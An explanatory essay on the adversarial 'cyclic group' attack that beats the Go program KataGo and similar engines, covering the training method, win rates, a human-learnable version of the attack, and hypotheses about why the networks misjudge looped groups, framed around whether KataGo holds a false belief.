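# KataGo's misjudgement of cyclic groups in Go: is it a false belief about the board?

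## Go, KataGo and the idea of misrepresenting a board

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go. David Wu published it in 2019, and it plays far better than any human. Professionals and amateurs use it to practise and to analyse their games. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The opponent wins more than 97 percent of its games this way. A human would easily see the trap, but for most of such a game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent.

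The obvious description is that KataGo mistakenly believes its ring is safe. This assumes that there is a fact about whether the ring is safe, that something inside KataGo is about that fact, and that it is false. The rules of Go are enough to establish the first assumption. The other two are open, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how KataGo works.

### Stones, liberties and eyes

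Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a *group*, and an empty point next to a group is one of its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes all its stones from the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra for moving second. The higher score wins.

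Liberties belong to the group as a whole, and a liberty shared by several stones counts only once, as *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) states for its own Go program. A lone stone in the open has four liberties. Three stones in an L have seven, although the empty neighbours of each stone add up to eight, because the point inside the corner of the L touches two of the stones. So the points next to a single stone don't determine how many liberties its group has.

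Some groups can't be captured. For example, Black might have stones on a2, b2, c2, d2 and d1 in the lower left corner of the board, surrounded by white stones that are themselves safe. (Columns are lettered from the left and rows numbered from the bottom.) The black stones enclose three empty points, a1, b1 and c1. If Black plays b1 first, the space splits into two separate holes, a1 and c1, which players call *eyes*. White can then fill every outside liberty and still not capture the group, because a white stone in either eye would have no liberties, while the other eye would still give the black group one. If White plays b1 first, Black can never make two eyes, and the group is lost.

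A group is *alive* if its owner can prevent its capture with correct play, and *dead* if not. The five black stones are alive with Black to move and dead with White to move, so judging a group often requires knowing whose turn it is. A dead group may stay on the board for a long time, since nobody needs to hurry to capture it. Two eyes are the most common way to live, but a group can also break out and join a safe one, or capture some of the stones around it. When two groups of opposite colour shut each other in, the players race to capture them, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

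A *cyclic group* is one that loops around and connects back to itself, usually with enemy stones inside. Go has no special rule for such groups. Liberties on the inner and outer sides count like any others, and the group comes off the board when it has none left.

### Why there is a fact to be wrong about

Under fixed rules, whether a group "can be saved" is a fact about the position, though it may sound like a judgement on which good players could reasonably differ. The matches between KataGo and its attackers follow a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set for computer Go, under which no move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Because the number of arrangements is finite, every game ends.

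Let $S(p)$ be 1 if the owner can save a given group from position $p$, and 0 if not, where a position includes whose turn it is and whatever history the repetition rule needs. If the group has left the board, $S(p)$ is 0. If the game has ended with the group still there, $S(p)$ is 1. In every other position, $S(p)$ is the highest value among the positions one move later if the owner is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. Because every line of play ends, this definition gives every position exactly one value, which doesn't depend on either player's skill or anyone's opinion.

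Nobody can do this calculation for a full board in the middle of a game, since Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. $S$ still has a definite value, even when people can't work it out. In many positions the relevant lines are short enough for a strong player to read out. A Go expert among Wang and colleagues manually reviewed games KataGo had lost and identified the last position in each from which it could still have won with best play on both sides. The expert could have made mistakes, but whether KataGo could still have won from a given position has a definite answer.

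The clearest case is *unconditional life*, which the computer scientist David Benson defined in 1976. A group is unconditionally alive if the opponent cannot capture it by playing any number of moves in a row while the owner passes. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whose turn it is or on the owner playing correctly. The same notion appears in KataGo's rulebook (2021) under the name "pass-alive".

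Benson also gave a procedure that finds these groups without any search. For Black, it starts with all black groups and all the regions that black stones enclose. A region is *vital* to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The procedure removes each group that has fewer than two vital regions, then each region that has a removed group on its border, and repeats these steps until there is nothing more to remove. The remaining groups are exactly the unconditionally alive ones. In the corner example, once Black has a stone on b1, the group has two vital regions of one point each, so it remains. A state that represented this group as open to capture would be as plainly false as one that represented 7 as even.

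Before Black plays b1, the group has only one vital region, of three points, so it fails Benson's test even if it is Black's turn and the group is alive. The test misses many safe points in practice. Niu and Müller, in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, ran it on the final positions of 31 amateur games, and it proved only 16.9 percent of the points safe. Their own solver, which lets the defender answer each attacking move and searches through the replies, proved 51.3 percent. Most living stones survive because their owner is ready to answer an attack, and KataGo loses its rings when it has an answer available but does not play it.

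Life and death in Go is hard to define. *2.3.8 Problems in the Rules of Life, Death, and Seki (1)*, a commentary on the rules, concludes that theorists have repeatedly failed to produce a direct, rigorous definition. One source of trouble is *ko*, a shape in which the players could recapture a single stone forever if the rules allowed it. Whether a group survives a ko can depend on threats at the other end of the board. *A library of eyes in Go, I* (Wolf, 2009) deals with this by defining life and death through a procedure that works out how many outside threats a player needs to win the local fight. But these difficulties arise mainly because human players stop early, agree on which stones are dead and remove them without playing out the capture. In KataGo's matches, the computer clears stones stranded inside pass-alive areas and otherwise scores the board as it stands, so a player has to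 capture any other group to get credit for killing it. $S$ takes the whole board into account, including threats.

A group that can be saved isn't always worth saving, and strong players give up stones for something bigger elsewhere. KataGo aims to win the game, and it can lose a group and still win, so a state could be right about whether the group will die but wrong about who will win, or the reverse. In the cyclic attack, however, the ring is so large that losing it usually loses the game.

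### From board to move

KataGo first turns the board into numbers. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the network receives 18 yes-or-no marks for each point, plus ten numbers for general matters such as the rules in force and White's bonus points. Some marks record the positions of the stones and the last five moves. Others encode a little expert knowledge, which ordinary code computes exactly. Three show whether a stone's group has one, two or three liberties. Four concern *ladders*, running captures in which each of the attacker's moves threatens to take the group immediately and the defender never escapes. Two show each side's pass-alive areas.

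These marks are all accurate for a doomed ring. If the ring has nine liberties, the liberty marks are correctly blank, and if it has three, the mark for three liberties is on. The pass-alive mark never covers a ring that the opponent can capture. Any error therefore arises later in the network's computation.

The input then passes through the network's layers, most of which are *convolutions*. A convolution computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at the points around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The first layer uses a five-by-five square of points and the later ones use three-by-three squares, so each later layer lets information travel one point further. Wu's largest network in 2019 had 20 blocks of two such layers, enough to carry information across the board twice. The network that Wang and colleagues mainly attacked has 40 blocks. A few blocks also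 take averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point. No layer is designed to trace out a group, so if the network tracks groups at all, it does so through weights produced by training.

The network ends in several outputs, called *heads*. KataGo learns by playing against itself (self-play), starting from random play and using no human games. These games supply the targets that the heads are trained to predict.

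| Head | Output | Target in training | Role during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each move | How the tree search spread its effort over the moves | Guides the search |
| Value | Chances of a win, a loss or no result | The result of the self-play game | Guides the search |
| Ownership | A number from −1 to 1 for each point | Who owned the point when the self-play game ended | None |
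| Score | Probabilities for each final margin | The final margin of the self-play game | Guides the search a little |

The value head learns to predict how games between copies of KataGo turn out. Training penalises it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so the penalty is lowest when its output matches how often such positions were won. Suppose that Black can force a win, but only with one hard move, and that KataGo, playing Black, finds the move in ten games out of a hundred. The best output for the value head is then 0.1, although Black wins every time under perfect play. If both copies share a blind spot, the results do not reveal it, because the side that could punish the error also misses the chance. In a small share of positions, the training run tries an unusual move and uses the search's own estimate of the winning chances as the target instead of a game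 result.

Wu added the ownership head to speed up learning. When KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but a map of who ended up with which points does. Training without the ownership and score targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The head predicts the end of the game, though it seems a natural place to look for a judgement about a group's safety, and KataGo does use a prediction of this sort to propose dead stones when it plays on Go servers. Writing on a Go forum as lightvector (*Predicted ownership heatmaps*), Wu pointed to spots near a black corner stone that an early version of the head gave to White. No white stone stood there, but the head gave those spots to White because White often plays there later and keeps the point.

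Wang and colleagues describe all the additional heads as unused during play. This matches the 2019 design for the ownership head, but Wu made the search favour larger score margins as well as wins, so the score estimate has some influence on the moves.

The last stage is the tree search, which looks ahead before KataGo commits itself to a move. It starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, at each step taking the move $c$ with the highest value of

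$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average estimate over all positions examined so far after that move, $P(c)$ is the probability from the policy head, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has taken that move. The second term favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head but that the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, runs the network on it and updates the averages. KataGo examines a set number of positions, called *visits*, before each move, and then generally plays the move that the search took most often.

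Search makes KataGo much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that their main victim plays at the level of a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits it is stronger than any human. But except for finished games, every estimate in the search's averages comes from the network. If the network misjudges a ring in the same way throughout a branch, the average for that branch will also be wrong until the search is deep enough to reach positions that the network judges correctly.

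### False, missing or unused

Philosophers say that a state has *content* if the world has to be a certain way for the state to be true or accurate. The state *misrepresents* if the world is not that way. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank. A car with no gauge can also run out of fuel, but nothing in it misrepresents the tank. The same is true when a working gauge shows "empty" and the driver ignores it.

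"KataGo gets the ring wrong" is ambiguous in the same way, and could mean one of three things. First, some state of the system may represent the group as safe when it is not. Second, KataGo may have no state about the safety of this group at all. The value head has to output something for every position, and a confident 99 percent could come from the rest of the board. Third, some layer may distinguish a doomed ring from a safe one, while the later layers or the search make no use of the distinction. This third possibility requires the distinction to be present in a form that the rest of the system could use. It isn't enough that the input contains the position of every stone, since that is true of every position KataGo misplays.

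KataGo's moves alone don't distinguish these cases. In each, KataGo plays elsewhere while the ring can still be saved. It can also keep predicting a win with high confidence long after the ring can no longer be saved, which is how *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website on the attack, describes the typical game. Different parts of the system may also be in different conditions. For example, the value estimate might be false while an earlier layer holds the correct information unused.

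There are four views on whether KataGo represents the board falsely when it loses a ring that it could have saved. On the first, it has a false belief, because the state that guides its moves is true only if acting on it would succeed, and acting on it fails. On the second, training gave some state the function of tracking which groups are safe, and the state fails to do this for rings. On the third, the network correctly represents something else, a *proxy content* such as "scores high on a local liberty count", which usually goes with being alive but does not in a ring. On the fourth, KataGo has no beliefs about the board at all, and the only falsehood is in how people describe its play.

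## How the attack works and how often it succeeds

KataGo learns from games against itself, so it trains mostly on the kinds of position that arise in those games. To look for weaknesses in other kinds of position, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the *victim*. In a game the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage is that it can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, as anyone who downloads KataGo can. It has no access to the network's weights.

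### Training against a fixed victim

The adversary's network is much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks against 40, and it started from random weights. It learned the same way as KataGo, except that it played against the victim instead of a copy of itself. The victim's weights never changed, and the adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move.

The attack also changes the tree search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is the same program. The adversary faces a different program, so whenever the victim is to move in the adversary's search tree, the search runs the victim's policy head and samples a reply from its probabilities. This lets the adversary find plans that would be terrible against a competent player but work against KataGo, such as traps with an easy escape to which KataGo's policy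 head gives a low probability.

This shortcut treats the victim as if it played without search. The researchers also tried a more exact version, which runs the victim's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but the computation required grows in proportion to the victim's visits. They mostly used the shortcut, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns little from the results. It can still learn something from the extra training targets, such as ownership. The researchers also raised the difficulty in steps. KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers instead increased the victim's search from 2 visits per move to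 131,072, requiring a 75 percent win rate before each increase.

### The passing exploit

The first adversary this process produced won by exploiting the scoring rules rather than by capturing rings. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed, and the game ended. Under the match rules, KataGo got no points for an area that still had enemy stones in it, so the small corner was enough to win. This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

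In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5 percent and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it was following the human custom of removing dead stones without playing out the capture. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under the rules they used. Even so, the exploit is poor evidence that KataGo misjudges groups, because KataGo may well have been right that the stray stones could not survive and wrong only about what would happen if it passed. The attack also stopped working once KataGo was allowed a little search (32 visits per move).

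The researchers then patched the victim with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The patched victim won all 1,000 games against the passing adversary. It was nearly as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits.

Training a new adversary against the patched victim eventually produced the cyclic attack. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by luring KataGo into building a huge group with few liberties, then surrounding it with single stones that KataGo could capture but often left alone. This strategy beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but almost never at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly captured ring-shaped groups, and towards 500 million its traps began to take more moves to close, so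 they worked against deeper search. The final adversary also beats the unpatched KataGo, so it isn't exploiting a side effect of the patch.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, annotated a typical game, and his commentary is on the attack's website under the title *Game analysis*. In that game, the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, a superhuman setting, and the adversary played White.

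White's opening moves were poor, and by move 9 KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent. Pelrine agrees that a strong human playing Black would have had a large advantage, so this estimate was reasonable as a forecast against normal opposition.

At move 20, White began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones were dead by ordinary standards. White placed most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helped White later, because KataGo tends to leave moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

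At move 74, White started using the dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, White led KataGo into forming an isolated group that looped around and connected to itself. White gradually surrounded that group from outside.

Move 189 was Black's last chance to save the ring. Pelrine marks a point where a black stone would have done so and kept a winning lead of many points, and thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might find that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and $S$ for the ring went from 1 to 0. (The commentary attributes move 189 to the adversary, but Black played the odd-numbered moves.) White won 109 moves later, by 83.5 points.

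Forming a ring isn't always a mistake. In a game Pelrine later played by hand against KataGo, KataGo's best move at one point was to complete the ring. The serious mistake comes later, when KataGo doesn't make a defensive move that the ring needs.

Pelrine reviewed ten games that the adversary lost, and in each the adversary had produced a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend and so did not favor capturing immediately. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by joining another of its groups. Pelrine notes that most of these moves also made sense as routine play by someone far ahead. A win for KataGo is therefore weak evidence that any part of it detected the danger.

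### Win rates against more and more search

Wang and colleagues tested the final adversary against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with and without the patch.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
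| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures each come from only 50 games, so the true rates could be about ten points higher or lower. The researchers also ran the ten-million-visit victim on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in reasonable time, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Even so, more search clearly helps KataGo, but it still loses most games with an amount of search that takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

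To measure how much search helps, Pelrine took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of them. But the adversary adapted to deeper search during training. Pelrine compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 wins by an earlier version against low-search victims. On average, KataGo's last chance came 8.4 moves before the capture in the ten-million-visit games and 6.4 moves before it in the low-search games. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

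Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 of its own, and more search didn't help. It therefore doesn't win by looking further ahead than KataGo. Training it took only about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and an earlier version that used 7.6 percent already won 94 percent of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

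The adversary beats KataGo despite being a weaker Go player overall, so its wins suggest a particular flaw in KataGo rather than greater skill. The researchers put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. *Human games*, another page of the website, records that Tony Wang, also a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White.

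These tests were slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search used KataGo to predict its human opponents' replies. The researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have changed much, since the adversary does badly even against some other versions of KataGo. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A specific weakness in KataGo can explain this pattern, which couldn't occur if results depended only on overall playing strength.

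### Other programs and human attackers

The researchers also ran the adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still using KataGo's network to predict a different program's replies, so it kept preparing for moves its opponent didn't play. Even the best humans almost never beat either program.

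Pelrine's own games are better evidence that the programs share the weakness. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine learned to carry out the attack without any help from a computer. The method has four parts:

1. Place a small group for the program to surround.
2. Surround the ring that forms around it.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.
4. Hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

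Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits per move. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest program then available to play there. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, then five, then nine *handicap stones*, extra stones given to the weaker player at the start. A professional with a nine-stone head start would be almost certain to beat any human or program. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had obvious gaps at move 141, and the program could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, but it did neither and lost the group. Other people have since used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

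### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

For comparison, a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 showed what it took for the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, to beat KataGo by more ordinary means. Efimenko's course on the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), explains that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so Shin received two handicap stones and more time. The stones were worth about 17 points, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

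Shin still lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves, as 이 reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). He won the second by 4.5 points after choosing a long, complicated opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Afterwards he told reporters that at one point he had expected to lose.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a quiet contest over territory, in line with his plan to avoid fights and protect his lead. At move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a large area from the top of the board to the centre. None of these accounts mentions a captured ring, and the play they describe is almost the opposite of the cyclic attack, which gives KataGo a huge lead and then takes it back with one capture.

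Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* less accurately called him the first human to defeat KataGo, overlooking Pelrine's wins three years earlier.

Shin, the best player in the world, received two stones from KataGo and won two games out of three, while a strong amateur using the attack gave it nine stones and won. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Shin faced a newer version whose training had included cyclic positions since December 2022. Still, they show that the attack's success is far from what general skill at Go would predict.

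### Why this is not an ordinary blunder

KataGo doesn't play perfectly, so it must lose some games it could have won. Wang and colleagues list several known weaknesses of Go programs. Programs misread ladders, occasionally miss that an opponent can capture a very large group on the next move, and go wrong in a few complicated openings that require one unusual move, including the *flying dagger*, which Shin chose in his second game. KataGo's developer addressed the first two by adding the exact ladder and liberty marks described earlier to the input, and the third by adding many variations of these openings to the training.

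Most of these weaknesses are hard to turn into reliable wins. An opening trap depends on an exact sequence of moves, and copying the opponent's moves in mirror image fails as soon as a good move happens to break the symmetry. The cyclic attack, by contrast, works with either colour, in many different positions, and against programs that search deeply. The adversary also uses it on smaller boards, down to 12×12. Below that size, it doesn't form rings and doesn't win.

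The high win rate alone would not establish this. An adversary that can practise against a fixed program might find one sequence that beats it and repeat that sequence a thousand times, which would reveal little about how the program judges groups. Pelrine's games count against this explanation, because a human can't reproduce a long, exact sequence against a program that varies its replies, let alone against several programs. Pelrine learned a general plan, which is to make a ring and surround it.

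Strange moves alone aren't enough to beat KataGo. The researchers tried four simple strategies: random moves near the edge, moves in a spiral, entirely random moves, and mirror-image copying. These almost never won against the patched KataGo, even when it played without search.

In these games, a large ring under attack is a good predictor that KataGo will fail to defend when it needs to. These failures aren't random blunders, because an observer could expect them from the position. The pattern gives the four views on misrepresentation something definite to explain, but it doesn't by itself show which of them is right.

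The attack also transfers to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which have their own weights, so the weakness can't be an accident of one KataGo network. It more likely comes from something the programs share, such as convolutional networks trained on self-play games in which large rings were rare.

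## The suspected cause: counting around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network miscounts liberties when a group forms a loop. Posting as polytope in a 2023 online discussion of the attack, he suggested that the network passes liberty counts from stone to stone and adds them up along the way. On a ring, the counts would keep going round, and the same liberties would be added repeatedly. KataGo would then have an internal estimate of the ring's strength that is too high, but if Wu is wrong, there may be no such estimate to call false.

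### Passing counts from stone to stone

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. KataGo also takes averages over the whole board, but these don't show which stones are connected.

A simple way for such a network to judge a group would be to carry running totals of liberties along it. In Wu's example, a stone has one liberty of its own to the north and receives a total of 3 from the stones to its east, so it passes 4 to the west. If it receives 1 from the west, it passes 2 to the east. Enemy stones don't pass on this group's totals.

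This works for any group without a loop, however many branches it has, because only one path connects any two stones. A ring has two paths between any two stones, and a total passed along either one comes back to where it started. The total doesn't show which liberties it already includes, so the network adds them again.

A small example shows how fast the error grows. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $R_i(t)$ be the total that has arrived at stone $i$ from its lower-numbered side after $t$ steps:

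$$R_i(t+1) = \ell_{i-1} + R_{i-1}(t), \qquad R_i(0) = 0$$

The total from the other side, $L_i(t)$, works the same way, and the estimate at stone $i$ is $\ell_i + R_i(t) + L_i(t)$. Suppose there are 12 stones, numbered in order, and that stones 1, 5 and 9 have one liberty each while the rest have none. In an open chain, stones 1 and 12 are the ends, and nothing arrives from beyond them. In a ring, stone 12 is next to stone 1. The estimate at stone 3, which has no liberty of its own, develops like this:

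| Steps | Open chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 12 |

On the open chain, every stone's estimate reaches 3 within 11 steps and stays there. On the ring, another 3 liberties arrive from each direction every 12 steps. After 24 steps, 6 have arrived from each side, so the estimate at stone 3 is 12, though the group has only 3 liberties. Stopping the count sooner wouldn't solve the problem, because a liberty at one end of a 25-stone chain needs 24 steps to reach the other end.

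This arithmetic illustrates Wu's hypothesis, but no one has measured a circuit in KataGo that works this way. It also simplifies the board. In a real 12-stone ring, for example, any liberty on the inside touches at least two stones. KataGo's input also marks which groups have exactly one, two or three liberties, so a miscount would matter most while the ring has more than three, when there is also the most time to save it.

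Wu, posting as lightvector on a Go forum, had already given a simpler version in *Ars Technica article about go*. In that version, the procedure starts anywhere on the group and moves along it in every direction, counting eyes or liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the procedure never stops. Miscounting eyes would be especially serious, since one eye counted twice looks like the two eyes a group needs to live.

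### Why training would leave the error in place

A correct count is harder to learn because it has to keep track of which liberties it already includes. Another comment in the same discussion compares two ways of defining a group's liberties. The first is the number of distinct empty points next to the group. The second starts at one stone, counts the empty points next to it, and adds the same sum for each connected neighbour except the one it just came from. It then subtracts a correction for empty points that touch more than one of the group's stones.

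The set is the more elegant definition, but the sum takes less memory to compute. To make the sum agree with the set, the procedure has to remember every point it has visited. Forgetting to do this is a well-known programming mistake, since code that follows links without checking where it has been works on branching structures but can run forever on loops. The comment presents the comparison as a guess, without direct evidence from the network.

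The harder method would also rarely improve the network's predictions during training. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games contain a large loop in a group that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. Even when a ring occurs, overcounting often gives the right verdict, since many rings have enough liberties or eyes to live anyway.

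Stones around a one-point eye also form a small loop, but a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. It appears constantly in training, and the network has to recognise it to count eyes. The hypothesis therefore predicts errors on large rings but not on these small ones, which matches what Wu has observed.

### Evidence that the loop matters

Someone in the discussion objected that KataGo solves other life-and-death problems involving groups with inside liberties, so a failure to count them can't fully explain its misjudgement. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis. KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large loop and fails consistently when there is one, so the difference must come from the loop.

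Wu also tested this by editing positions to make *minimal pairs*. The two positions in a pair differ by a stone or two and are almost alike in every fact that matters to play, but the loop is closed in one and broken in the other. Wu broke the loop with a *crosscut*, in which each side's stones cut the other's diagonally, so that the enemy stones inside stayed trapped. KataGo misjudged the positions with a closed loop but not those with a broken one, whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

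These edits are evidence against the simpler explanation that KataGo has learned to treat any large, connected group as safe. A ring with one cut is still large and mostly connected, yet KataGo judges it correctly. But the edits don't show that the network counts liberties, because any procedure that works on branching groups and fails on loops would produce the same pattern.

Wu ran three other independent programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test positions by hand, and the policy and value outputs of all three were badly wrong about cyclic groups. This is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF, because it doesn't depend on whether an adversary trained against KataGo can lead a different program into a cyclic position. But it doesn't identify the cause, because all these programs combine convolutional networks with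 self-play.

Wu was over 70 percent confident that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples are the main reason for the weakness, even if the account of liberty counts is wrong in its details.

### A second rule that fails on loops

By March 2026 Wu was more cautious. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He still pointed to rare data and to rules of thumb that fail on loops, but this time his example was a rule about eyes.

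An eye is *false* if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The stones around the eye can then form two separate groups. If the opponent fills the other liberties of one group and threatens to capture it, the owner has to fill the eye to connect the two.

The rule fails for a shape called the *two-headed dragon*, in which the two groups meet again at a second eye of the same kind, forming a loop. Each group has a liberty in both eyes, so the opponent can't capture either group by filling one eye. Both groups live, even though the rule calls both eyes false. Wu says this shape confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

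The corner rule can't explain KataGo's losses by itself, because it makes a living loop look dead, whereas the attack depends on KataGo treating an endangered loop as safe. Counting the same liberties or eyes twice would produce the second error. The interview therefore supports the idea that ordinary rules of thumb fail on loops, but adds little evidence of overcounting.

### A Go program without convolutions

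If the telephone-like structure of convolutions causes the error, a network without that structure should avoid it. When Wu published his hypothesis, he knew of nobody who had tried a different architecture in Go, and he thought either result was possible. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later ran the experiment in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

Researchers replaced KataGo's convolutions with a *vision transformer*, a type of network originally designed for images. In each layer, every point can receive information from every other point, and the network computes how much weight to give each one. Information about a liberty on the far side of a group can therefore reach a stone directly, without passing through the stones in between. The network had 16 layers and trained only on games it played against itself, so it can't have learned the weakness from a convolutional program's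 games.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation, but the researchers estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move. *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack's website, describes three games against professionals. The transformer beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li, losing the first after misplaying the flying dagger opening and winning the second after Li agreed to avoid that opening.

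The researchers took the original cyclic adversary and trained it further against the transformer. It then won 78 percent of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. In one game, the adversary had a group in the centre by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the stones inside, but the adversary built a new group in the same space. By move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a cyclic attack.

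The original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, with no extra training. The transformer is well below its full strength at that setting, but the adversary is so weak that amateurs beat it, so even these few wins suggest that the transformer has the same flaw as KataGo. The transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11×11, so the error doesn't require a ring that stretches across a full-sized board.

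Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the weakness. The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, which is evidence against Wu's explanation based on how convolutions pass information. But convolutions could still contribute to KataGo's error, since two kinds of network can make the same mistake for different reasons.

The experiment also doesn't rule out overcounting. A transformer can draw on every point at once, but to count a group's liberties it still has to work out which stones belong to the group. It might do this by tracing connections from neighbour to neighbour over several layers, and that procedure could go round a loop more than once. The transformer's results don't show whether it does this.

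Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, a 6-block network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races. But the 40-block network that Wang and colleagues attacked has enough layers for information to cross the board several times, so a lack of layers can't be its main problem. If Wu is right about counting, extra layers could make the error worse by letting the totals go round the loop more times.

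### Self-play or rare examples

With convolutions set aside, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that succeeds against that copy.

A participant in the discussion with Wu pointed out that self-play and architecture could both be responsible. If a network can't recognise loops in general, an opponent that builds rings in the top left corner may teach it to avoid them there. The opponent can then move to the top right, and as the network learns to avoid rings there, it loses what it learned about the top left. This could repeat around the four corners forever, because the network can't avoid rings everywhere and still win.

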